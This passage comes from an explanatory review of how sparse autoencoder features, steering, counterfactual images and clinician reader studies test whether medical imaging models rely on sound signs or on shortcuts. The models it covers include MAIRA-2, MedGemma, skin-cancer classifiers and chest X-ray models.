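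Wesp and colleagues also described each image by its five most active features and searched for others with a similar profile. With BiomedParse, the images found this way had an average similarity to the original of 0.954, compared with 0.976 when the search used the full embedding. Searching with a single feature already scored 0.93, so even a very simple method scores high on this measure. In another test, a language model translated a written request for abdominal CT images of an elderly patient into matching features. The search returned abdominal CT images with the DINOv3 features but chest images with the BiomedParse features. It didn't reliably handle the patient's age, and the team tried only this one request.

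The scans in this study show essentially normal anatomy because the dataset excludes cases of disease. A feature for "abdominal CT" may help someone search an archive, but it does little to explain why a model missed a tumour. No clinician checked the feature names, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

### Turning a feature up or down

A name describes what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature does to the output. To find that out, researchers change the feature and run the model again. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal numbers:

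new numbers = old numbers + α × direction of the feature

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α weakens it. Bouzid and colleagues applied α values of 10 and −10 to MAIRA-2 at every token for 7,906 chest X-ray studies. A language model then compared each steered report with the original and scored changes that matched the feature's name separately from all other significant changes.

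In one case, turning up a feature for reports without comparisons to earlier films changed "lung volumes are lower" to "lung volumes are low" without altering the findings. In one report, turning up the feature for pleural effusion added a small left effusion that the original had ruled out. It also changed the explanation for an opacity at the base of the left lung from possible infection to probable partial collapse. Effusion and collapse often occur together, so the model may have learned the association from real patients.

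Other side effects are harder to excuse. Bouzid and colleagues found a feature named for notifying doctors immediately by telephone. One report then gained a right pneumothorax and a left effusion, but no mention of a phone call. Radiologists phone colleagues about a pneumothorax, so the feature might stand for urgent findings in general. If so, its name was misleading even though it had scored 0.86 in the detection test.

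Reports rarely changed only in the intended way. Even for the best feature, just 11.3% did. For several features, more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways, while almost none changed as intended. About 35% of reports didn't change.

Some of these failures come from the scoring. Turning up the effusion feature should change nothing when the report already describes effusions on both sides. When the original report said only that nothing had changed, a more detailed steered report counted as a large side effect. The feature's name might also be wrong, the feature might cover several things at once, or adding the same amount at every token might disrupt the model. Bouzid and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. They cite a general benchmark in which almost all steering methods did far worse than changing the model's instructions or training it further.

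The results mean that doctors can't reliably control a model's output by adjusting a feature, even when its label is accurate. For example, a hospital couldn't safely turn down the "pneumothorax" feature in MAIRA-2 to stop false alarms, because other findings in the generated report might change too.

### Why a reworded question can change the answer

Intervening on a feature has been more informative when researchers started from a known fault. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied models that change their answer when a doctor rewords the question. For the same X-ray, such a model might answer no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?"

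The benchmark pairs 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam with 92,856 rewordings. GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, and another language model removed those that changed the meaning. Depending on the model and dataset, 3 to 37% of answers flipped between yes and no. Replacing a term with a synonym flipped 6 to 8% of answers, while changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" flipped 25 to 35%. A model can answer with perfect consistency while ignoring the X-ray, so a low flip rate doesn't prove that the model is good.

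To look for a cause, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips by the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. They used a ready-made autoencoder from Google, trained on the general-purpose Gemma model that MedGemma builds on. For each pair of questions, they compared the features in layer 17, about halfway through the model. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most.

To interpret the feature, Sadanandan and Behzadan varied the wording of the question instead of collecting the examples that activated it most. The feature was highly active (280 to 386) for formal wording such as "Is there evidence of X?" and barely active (0 to 50) for casual wording such as "Can you see X?". The word "evidence" alone doesn't explain the difference, because "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" scored 342 and "Any evidence of X here?" only 68. They conclude that the feature registers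 formality, and that formal questions make the model less likely to answer yes. However, they tested few such pairs, and "Is cardiomegaly present?" differs from "Big heart?" in length and vocabulary as well as tone, so it remains unclear exactly what the feature represents.

The evidence that the feature affects the answer is stronger. When the researchers subtracted the change in feature 3818 from the model's internal numbers, the preference for yes or no moved on average 45% of the way back to where it had been before the rewording. In 23 of the 158 cases, the original answer returned. These were the same cases in which they had found the feature, so they also switched it off for a larger set of questions:

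| Change to the model or question | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature 3818 switched off | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Question rewritten to a fixed template | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off a random feature had no effect. On the Spanish films, switching off feature 3818 reduced the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, so the effect was not confined to the data that led to its discovery. (The paper gives several starting rates for the same model, between 6.7% and 18.2% on the American films, so comparisons are safest within a single experiment.)

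The fixed template, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", achieved two thirds of the improvement with a smaller loss of accuracy. It requires no autoencoder and no access to the model's internal numbers, so a hospital that only wanted steadier answers could start with it. The autoencoder added the explanation that the tone of a question can affect the diagnosis. A doctor can check for this problem in a particular case by asking the same question formally and then casually.

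### Features with names from pathologists

Another way to get trustworthy names is to have experts supply them. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) did this for prostate cancer in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shape of its glands, from pattern 3, with well-formed glands, to pattern 5, where the glands have largely disappeared. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on biopsies, then adjusted it using 812 tissue samples on which three pathologists had outlined structures such as sieve-like cribriform glands. This linked 69 of the features to six named structures.

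A second network uses all 2,048 features to grade the tissue. To test whether it depends on the named features, Zafeiriou and colleagues set them to zero and counted how many areas the network still assigned to each pattern. For comparison, they also zeroed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active equally often.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Change after random removals |
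|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network clearly relies on the named features for patterns 3 and 5. For pattern 4, removing the named features left nearly half of the assignments in place, which means that much of the evidence is in unnamed features. Removing the features for well-formed glands also increased the pattern 4 areas by 52% across the whole test set, which suggests that the network grades tissue as more aggressive when evidence of pattern 3 is missing. The random sets may be a lenient comparison, because the named features are mostly active in tumour tissue and the random ones may not be. Removing unnamed features that are also active in tumours would be a stricter control.

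This system takes its feature names from a list, like the concepts in a bottleneck model, so it loses part of the appeal of autoencoders: the names can't reveal a cue that pathologists hadn't thought of. Its results also varied between scanners, even with named features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with two pathologists was 0.80 and 0.75 for slides from a Leica scanner, but 0.66 and 0.63 for slides from a Hamamatsu scanner. For one biopsy, all three pathologists assigned the highest grade group, 5, as did the system using the Leica scan, but it assigned 4 using the Hamamatsu scan.

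### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, which affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders several times on the same language model and data, changing only the random start. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, only 30% of the features appeared in the other runs. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard a set of features as a useful way to divide up the model's internal numbers, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. So if one autoencoder finds no feature for chest drains in a clinical model, a second one trained on the same model might.

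*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence of sparse autoencoders. It found that the features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild the embedding and predict the output. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording. Groups of them also tend to occupy the same region of the embedding space in every run, so different autoencoders may be dividing up the same information in different ways. However, this evidence appears to come from language models, and a rare detail in a medical image could be the finding that matters.

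Expert labels seem to improve stability. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming step seven times, including three times with newly trained autoencoders. For five of the six structures, the accuracy of the resulting maps changed by less than 0.01. For comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside a tumour, accuracy ranged from 0.719 to 0.860.

Critics also object that the rebuilt embedding is never perfect, so a doctor who inspects the features is inspecting an approximation of the model. How much this matters depends on the task. On biopsies from the hospital that supplied the training data, Zafeiriou and colleagues' grading network outlined the patterns slightly less accurately from the features than an identical network did from the original embeddings (0.728 against 0.742, where 1 is a perfect match). On biopsies from another hospital, the features gave better results for patterns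 4 and 5. The autoencoder may have discarded details specific to the first hospital. However, averages like these wouldn't reveal the loss of a rare finding.

When the tester already knows what to look for, a linear probe often does as well as a sparse autoencoder. On 143 tissue samples, the autoencoder's named features detected pattern 5 with areas under the curve of 0.915 to 0.980, depending on which pathologist served as the reference. A probe trained on the ordinary embeddings with the same labels reached 0.917 to 0.969. On 101 other samples, the probe's results varied much more, from 0.540 to 0.968, compared with 0.846 to 0.919 for the features. The main argument for autoencoders is therefore that they can find cues nobody has listed and allow testers to remove them.

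### Using features to find a fault

In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one such cue, the scanner's signature, from a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return. They had 8,141 tissue samples, each digitized in two ways. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two versions apart using an autoencoder's features, then switched off the features the classifier relied on most.

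The benefit was small. Under four unfamiliar conditions, such as thinner or thicker tissue sections, the average area under the curve was 0.614 for the ordinary embeddings, 0.610 after the researchers switched off 256 features, and 0.622 after they switched off 3,500 of the 3,840. For thin sections, the result remained worse than with the ordinary embeddings. The scanner's signature evidently isn't confined to a few features. Many of the features that distinguished the scans also responded to real tissue, and only some were active on the empty background. Witte and colleagues leave a review of the features by pathologists to future work.

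People have used features to find faults more directly. Witte and colleagues report that the developers of ProtoMIL, a classifier for pathology slides, had experts pick out features that responded to ink or staining artefacts, then switched those features off. Renzulli and colleagues cite earlier work that used sparse autoencoders to uncover biases in the data behind melanoma detectors. Someone with no knowledge of neural networks can easily recognize ink in the images that activate a feature. A feature for a particular hospital's image processing would be much harder to spot, because the images that activate it most strongly might look ordinary.

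A convincing test would begin by training a model to use a known shortcut, for example with data in which one hospital supplies nearly all the pneumonia cases. One group of clinicians would then examine the features without being told what was wrong, while a second group would see only the model's answers and error rates. If the first group found the shortcut more often, that would show that the features help clinicians detect it.

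Radiologists can already start examining what MAIRA-2 has learned, because Bouzid and colleagues have published the autoencoder and the names of its features. Anyone can look up the chest tube feature, but testing whether it makes the model more likely to report a pneumothorax requires someone who can run the model with that feature switched off.

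## Can altered images show which signs change the answer?

A counterfactual image is a version of an image altered so that one property changes and the rest stays the same. A doctor may find it easier to compare the two versions than to interpret the unnamed features of a sparse autoencoder. If a classifier labels a mole malignant, but labels the same mole benign when the surrounding skin is paler, then the colour of that skin affects the classifier's answer. Covering part of an image can show which area the model used, but not whether it responded to that area's colour, texture or size. It also can't test a property of the whole image, such as a pink tint.

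A tester can change a chosen property of an image and see whether the model's answer changes. Alternatively, software can search for any small change that flips the answer, and doctors then identify what changed. The search can find cues that nobody suspected, but it often changes several properties at once.

### How software makes the image

*CheXplaining in Style* (2022) describes a typical arrangement for chest X-rays. An encoder turns the film into an embedding, a generator turns an embedding back into a film, and the classifier under test scores the result. The classifier itself stays fixed. The software changes the embedding until the classifier's output crosses the threshold, and keeps the new film as close as possible to the old one. The usual objective, which *Counterfactual Training* (2026) sets out, is to find the image *x′* with the lowest cost:

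cost = prediction error(f(x′), target) + λ × distance(x, x′)

Here *x* is the original image, f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered image, and λ sets how heavily each change is penalized. In an invented example, a classifier gives a mole a 0.80 probability of melanoma, and the target is 0.10. The prediction error is the squared difference between the output and the target.

| Version of the picture | Output | Distance from original | Cost if λ = 0.5 | Cost if λ = 5 |
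|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Lighter mole | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Lighter mole, fewer brown spots on the skin around it | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| A different, harmless mole | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.50 |

With λ at 0.5, the software selects the third version. A dermatologist who compares it with the original would learn that the classifier reacts to the mole's colour, which is reasonable, and apparently also to spots on the surrounding skin, which is less reasonable. The second row shows that lightening the mole alone isn't enough to cross a threshold of 0.50. With λ at 5, the software selects the unaltered original, so the dermatologist learns nothing.

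### Five skin-cancer classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, ran the best-known audit of this kind. Some of them had earlier exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 models. They examined five classifiers that take only images:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a famous academic model
- ModelDerm, an academic model with a later version approved for use in Europe
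- the phone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD)
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller imitation of a competition winner

For each classifier, the team trained one generator on magnified images taken with a dermatoscope and another on ordinary photographs. Each generator was trained to make images that looked real, produced the requested output from the classifier and could be turned back into the original. The original technique gave the last requirement a weight of 100. The team chose a weight of 3 by eye to make the changes large enough to notice. How much change a dermatologist sees therefore depends partly on a setting that is independent of the classifier.

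The generator made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each picture. In one published example, Scanoma gave the benign version a score of 0.08, below its threshold of 0.50. That version had lighter pigment and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

Two dermatologists compared the pairs without knowing which version was which or which classifier was involved. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped their descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists could still add to. Twenty pairs took about half an hour.

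| What changed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on magnified images | Recognized warning sign |
| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Recognized warning sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | May indicate sun exposure, but not part of any diagnostic guideline |
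| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | May hint at age or body site |
| Pinker picture | Varied between classifiers | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin, in ordinary photographs | More malignant | Skin tone, lighting or shadow |

The effect in the last row is the most troubling, and it was strongest in SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues couldn't tell whether the generator had changed the skin tone or the lighting, but either could lead to more false alarms for patients with dark skin.

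The team tested one suspected cue, colour, without a generator by shifting the colours of 20,260 real images with a formula and running the classifiers again. DeepDerm rated pinker images as more benign and Scanoma rated them as more malignant, as the altered images had suggested. This is strong evidence that colour affects both classifiers' answers. The team had no comparable way to add skin grooves or a pigment network to a real photograph without changing anything else, so the evidence for those signs still depends on the generator.

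The audit also can't rank the signs by importance, because the dermatologists recorded how often each sign changed. That frequency depends on how common the sign is, how easily the generator can draw it and how easily people notice it. The sample was selective too, since only 92 of 889 ordinary photographs passed the team's checks on image quality and classifier output for all five classifiers.

Agreeing with dermatologists did not guarantee accuracy. Scanoma agreed best with them about which version of an image looked malignant, but other classifiers detected melanoma better. One of Scanoma's false alarms came from dark pigment and an atypical network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied that lesion too. Another came partly from a lack of skin grooves, and dermatologists would be unlikely to make that mistake.

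### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

Some classifiers make predictions from medical images that doctors can't make from the same images. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) studied eight prediction tasks, including several of this kind, using photographs of the outer eye, retinal images and chest X-rays. Their tool, StylEx, changes one coordinate of the image generator at a time and keeps the coordinates that change the classifier's output most. This separates visual changes that a single before-and-after pair would combine. A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists then looked at each change and proposed explanations.

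Some of the changes that raised the classifier's scores were textbook signs, such as spokes in the lens for cataract and an enlarged left ventricle for an abnormal chest film. But thicker eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin. The panel suspected a confounder, because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age and eyeliner also raised the classifier's score for female sex.

A thicker arcus, a pale ring around the cornea, lowered the score for poorly controlled blood sugar. This was medically unexpected because arcus becomes more common with age and blood sugar also tends to rise. The pictures came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere. The panel suggested that the older patients who remained were unusually healthy, an explanation that someone who knew only eyes or only neural networks could easily have missed.

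These explanations are hypotheses. Lang and colleagues say that their method doesn't establish causes and isn't meant for explaining an individual patient's result. The panel couldn't name some of the changes. Even a visible change can be hard to describe. For example, the paper links abnormal chest films to overexposure in its results but to underexposure in its abstract. A simple way to test the eyeliner explanation would be to compare the classifier's scores for real women with and without eyeliner who have the same haemoglobin level.

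### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

More recent tools let a tester request a specific change. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds signs of a disease to a real chest X-ray from a short text prompt. It takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card and doesn't need access to the internals of the model being tested.

A radiologist and a radiology resident, who didn't know the prompts, each judged 400 edited films. They rated 93% as realistic. Six of the eight requested findings appeared in 89 to 99% of cases, but emphysema appeared in 76% and lung nodules in 70%, so the team dropped those two. The readers saw no unedited films, as Cooke and colleagues concede, so nobody knows how many real films they would have rated as realistic.

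The team then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four X-ray models on the altered images. Scores also rose for diseases the team had not added. In Ark+, the less affected of the two foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, and that they give sicker-looking patients higher scores for everything.

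The edits themselves may explain part of this. When the team requested fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart also appeared in 92% of films, compared with 35 to 50% of the films edited for other diseases. A model is right to give such a film a higher score for an enlarged heart. But because the film contains both the requested and the unrequested change, the tester can't tell which one the model reacted to.

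A higher score for a hernia after adding fluid is harder to justify. But only the edited films had passed through a generator, which may leave traces that a model can detect and people can't see. To rule out these traces as the cause, the team could have passed the normal films through the generator without adding a disease and compared the edited films with those.

### Measuring unintended changes

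Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) include that control in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. They instruct the generator to change nothing and measure how much the X-ray changes anyway. They also make a change, reverse it and check whether the result matches the original. They then use separate classifiers to test whether the requested property changed and the others stayed the same.

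In the first check, a generator trained on films from one hospital distorted the area around the lungs on films from another, even when the request was to change nothing. The error was 0.092 on a scale where 0 means no visible difference, and it fell to 0.015 after the team adapted the part of the generator that encodes and redraws the image. A hospital would need to run this check on its own films before using a borrowed generator.

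The judges' results for four generators show how hard it is to change only one thing. The request here was to add or remove a pleural effusion:

| Generator | Effusion changed as requested | Patient's apparent sex preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| Diffusion model | 33.8% | 97.7% |
| Image-space flow | 49.7% | 97.7% |
| RadCF, the team's own model | 65.9% | 96.8% |

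The generator best at changing the effusion also changed the patient's apparent sex in almost a quarter of films. The others mostly left the patient's other features unchanged, but often failed to change the effusion. The judges are also neural networks, so some of these failures may be errors in judging.

Xing and colleagues also tested whether altered images can reveal a known shortcut. They trained ten classifiers, each on data in which the view (portable or standard film) predicted effusion more strongly than in the last. When they used RadCF to change the view, the effusion diagnosis changed 11% of the time with no planted shortcut and 47% of the time with the strongest. On real films, the area under the curve stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing could easily have missed the problem.

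This is good evidence because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. But a hospital that found the same 11% rate in a commercial model couldn't conclude that the model used a shortcut, since RadCF may sometimes alter the effusion along with the view.

### The generator's habits or the classifier's?

A generator learns what usually occurs together in its training images. If malignant moles often appear next to a ruler, it might add a ruler to the "malignant" version even though the classifier ignores rulers. DeGrave and colleagues started from a technique that compared each altered image only with real images that got the same classifier output. This encouraged the generator to copy anything typical of that group, so they compared altered images with all real images instead. They also trained some generators a second time and found that the same signs changed.

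Generators can also draw anatomy that no patient has. *TACE* (2024) reports that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ itself in medical images. Blinded comparisons with real images can catch this. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell altered retinal images from real ones. But a realistic image can still misrepresent what the classifier relies on. *COGENT* (2026), which alters three-dimensional CT scans to explain the lung cancer risk model Sybil, reports that its changes fall in regions an expert would reasonably consider tumour-like. That makes the explanation plausible, but a generator that had only learned where tumours occur might change the same regions.

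*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use a generator. Suppose a classifier finds no tumour on a brain scan. The software finds the most similar scan that was classified as showing a tumour, and takes the pixel values that were enough for that result. It then shifts a small patch of the first scan towards those values, step by step, until the classifier's answer changes. If the answer doesn't change, it tries a larger patch.

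Every change can be traced to a real scan, and Kelly and colleagues report that the altered images stay closer to the originals than images made by generators do. They deliberately don't require the patch to look like disease, because even an absurd patch exposes a weakness if it flips the answer. But the method itself also affects what the patches look like, for example by starting from rectangles. A patch that flips the answer shows what the classifier would label a tumour, which isn't necessarily what it relies on in real patients.

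Tests of vision-language models need a further control, because the models may react to signs of editing. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there a polyp?" but "no" after software paints over the polyp. The answer may have changed because the polyp was gone, or only because that spot had been retouched. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes painting over a ring of equal area that starts two pixels outside the polyp. The polyp is still there, so the answer should still be "yes." The paper also notes that studies of this kind almost never have physicians verify the edited findings.

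*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a related test to whole reports. For each phrase, the software finds the image region the phrase seems to describe and disrupts it, and the model then generates a new report. If "small left effusion" still appears, the phrase may not depend on the image, or the software may have picked the wrong region.

The most convincing check is to change what is being photographed instead of editing the picture. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes an experiment on a skin-cancer system approved for use in Europe. Investigators compared the system's output before and after they marked patients' skin with surgeons' violet dye, and found that it relied partly on the marks. The test used no image generator, and a clinic could repeat it with a pen and a camera. When a suspected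 sign can't be added to a patient, a tester can compare real images that differ in that sign but are otherwise well matched.

A sign that never appears in altered images may still affect the classifier's answer. *DISSECT* (2021) points out that the technique DeGrave and colleagues adapted finds only one way to change the answer, when there may be several. If a chest drain and a visible lung edge are each enough for the classifier to diagnose pneumothorax, the altered images may show only one of them.

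### Showing similar patients instead

Software can also explain an output with real images. *MiMICRI*, a study of heart-image classifiers, describes two ways to do this. One shows a similar case from the training data, and the other shows prototypes, which are typical image patches that resemble parts of the new image. Neither method requires generating artificial anatomy, and with a similar case, a doctor may be able to look up how the earlier patient's illness turned out.

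If the software chose the cases using the model's own embeddings, the doctor learns which patients the model places close together. If a separate search tool chose them, the cases may help with the diagnosis but aren't evidence of how the model reached its answer.

Even with the model's own embeddings, the doctor has to guess what made the cases similar. Two films may both show an effusion, but they may also come from the same portable machine. In the pathology models that de Jong and colleagues tested, the closest misleading patches often came from the same hospital, which a pathologist comparing the tissue might never notice. Prototypes have the same weakness, even in models that calculate the diagnosis from the similarity to stored patches. The match contributes to the output in those models, but it could still be based on stain or brightness.

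A doctor who suspects the match is due to the portable machine could ask for the closest earlier cases on standard films. If those patients had no effusion, the original match would be much less reassuring. To find out whether the machine also affected the diagnosis, someone would still have to change the view and run the model again.

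## Do explanations help doctors catch a wrong model?

Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia because the patient is over 80, and a faithful heat map shows that it relied on the patient's thinning bones, a sign of age. The map helps the patient only if the doctor notices the highlighted bones, recognizes them as a bad reason for the diagnosis and rejects it. Researchers test this in reader studies, where clinicians judge cases under different conditions, such as with and without an explanation.

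Reader studies measure four outcomes that people often confuse: whether clinicians like the explanation, whether they trust the model more because of it, whether they make better decisions when the model is right, and whether they reject its answer when it is wrong. Only the last outcome measures whether clinicians catch the model's errors.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical image models. This is how the studies that measured each outcome directly turned out:

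| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring one explanation to another | 18 | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the model may be wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The review counts higher trust as a positive result, although trusting a wrong model more is harmful. The row on decisions doesn't separate cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong. About two thirds of the studies had ten participants or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% as having a high risk of bias.

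### Liking the explanation and trusting the model

Doctors and patients may want different explanations, so a hospital might need one for each. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report on a study that used clinical scenarios, doctors and stand-ins for patients both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning (for example, "the model would not have predicted heart failure if the heart had been smaller"). But neither group's satisfaction shows whether an explanation describes the model accurately.

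The largest study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues also favoured counterfactuals. It randomly assigned 118 participants to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heat map. Those who saw the counterfactual images were more satisfied and trusted the model more. The participants were not experts, although the review counts them among its 861 clinicians, so this good evidence about what people like is only weak evidence about what would help a radiologist.

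People may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. In a test described in the review, 27 ophthalmologists worked with six kinds of output from an AI model and often understood less than they thought. Doctors who have misread a heat map can therefore still rate it as clear in a questionnaire.

Explanations can increase trust without any evidence that they are faithful to the model. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, experts reported more trust after seeing Grad-CAM heat maps in 86.7% of their evaluations. The paper warns that agreement with experts makes the maps plausible but doesn't prove that they describe how the network decided. The maps also worked less well on images with staining artefacts, overlapping cells or unusual cell types, which are the cases where a doctor most needs to check the model.

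Chanda and colleagues measured several of these outcomes together in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). Their system named the features of a mole that supported its diagnosis in dermatologists' terms and marked their locations. Dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations than when it gave the same support without them, but they were not measurably more accurate. Measuring only confidence and trust would have made the explanations look successful.

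### Better decisions when the model is right

An explanation can improve accuracy just by persuading doctors to accept good advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only cases where the advice was correct. Anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have raised their scores, including a persuasive explanation unrelated to the model.

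Another common problem is that clinicians read the same images twice. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists judged 912 CT images, first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Some or all of the improvement could have come from having seen the images before.

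An improvement that came from the model's answer can also easily be mistaken for an effect of the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study that measured the two separately. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with a heat map added as an explanation. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted were wrong.

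The most encouraging recent result comes from a model that used both text and images. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4:

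- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explained reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

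The comparison doesn't establish this, because the groups received advice of different quality. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, and 13 when it listed five. A radiologist who always copied that diagnosis without reading the reasons would have scored 80%, 75% or 65%. Better advice could explain much of the difference between the groups. The paper reports no significant difference between the model's scores for step-by-step reasoning and for the other formats, but that test concerns how the formats would compare on other cases. The step-by-step group still received more correct diagnoses on the 20 cases in the study.

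The evidence for differences between formats also weakened after the team adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics. The step-by-step group still outperformed the group without help, but its lead over the groups given the other two formats was no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

In the researchers' published example, a woman who has been blind in one eye for years has a mass behind that eye and growths in her liver. The step-by-step explanation cites all three findings, which the written description already mentions. It may well help a radiologist recognize an eye cancer that has spread, but it could have been written without the images. To measure the effect of the explanation alone, researchers would have to give every group the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, and vary only the explanation.

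### Rejecting the model when it is wrong

In a randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this directly with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 without. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was responsible. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) notes that the predictions were systematically biased in three of the nine.

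The researchers had built the bias in on purpose. One model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray, and those for the biased models marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density. These heat maps therefore exposed the fault, which many real heat maps don't do.

Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without the model, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article by Malcom and Smith from the University of Michigan, where the team works. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps didn't help clinicians recover.

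Biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance about four times as much as sound ones helped it. At those rates, clinicians without heat maps would do better to ignore the model if more than about one in five of its predictions were biased in this way. The clinicians were reading case descriptions, though, and might have been more careful with real patients.

The heat maps may have failed because they were hard to interpret. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. On a chest X-ray, the ribs lie over the lungs, so highlighted bone can look like highlighted lung. Even a clinician who recognized the bone would have to work out that the model was using bone density to estimate age, and using age as a proxy for disease. A sentence such as "this model gives almost everyone over 80 a high pneumonia score" would have been much easier to act on.

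Explanations can also make doctors agree too quickly. In a randomized experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI tool but was actually prepared by radiologists. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Half of the design used boxes to mark the important area on the patient's X-ray, and the other half showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

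| Advice | Physicians' accuracy with boxes | Physicians' accuracy with a typical film |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All cases | 76% | 71% |

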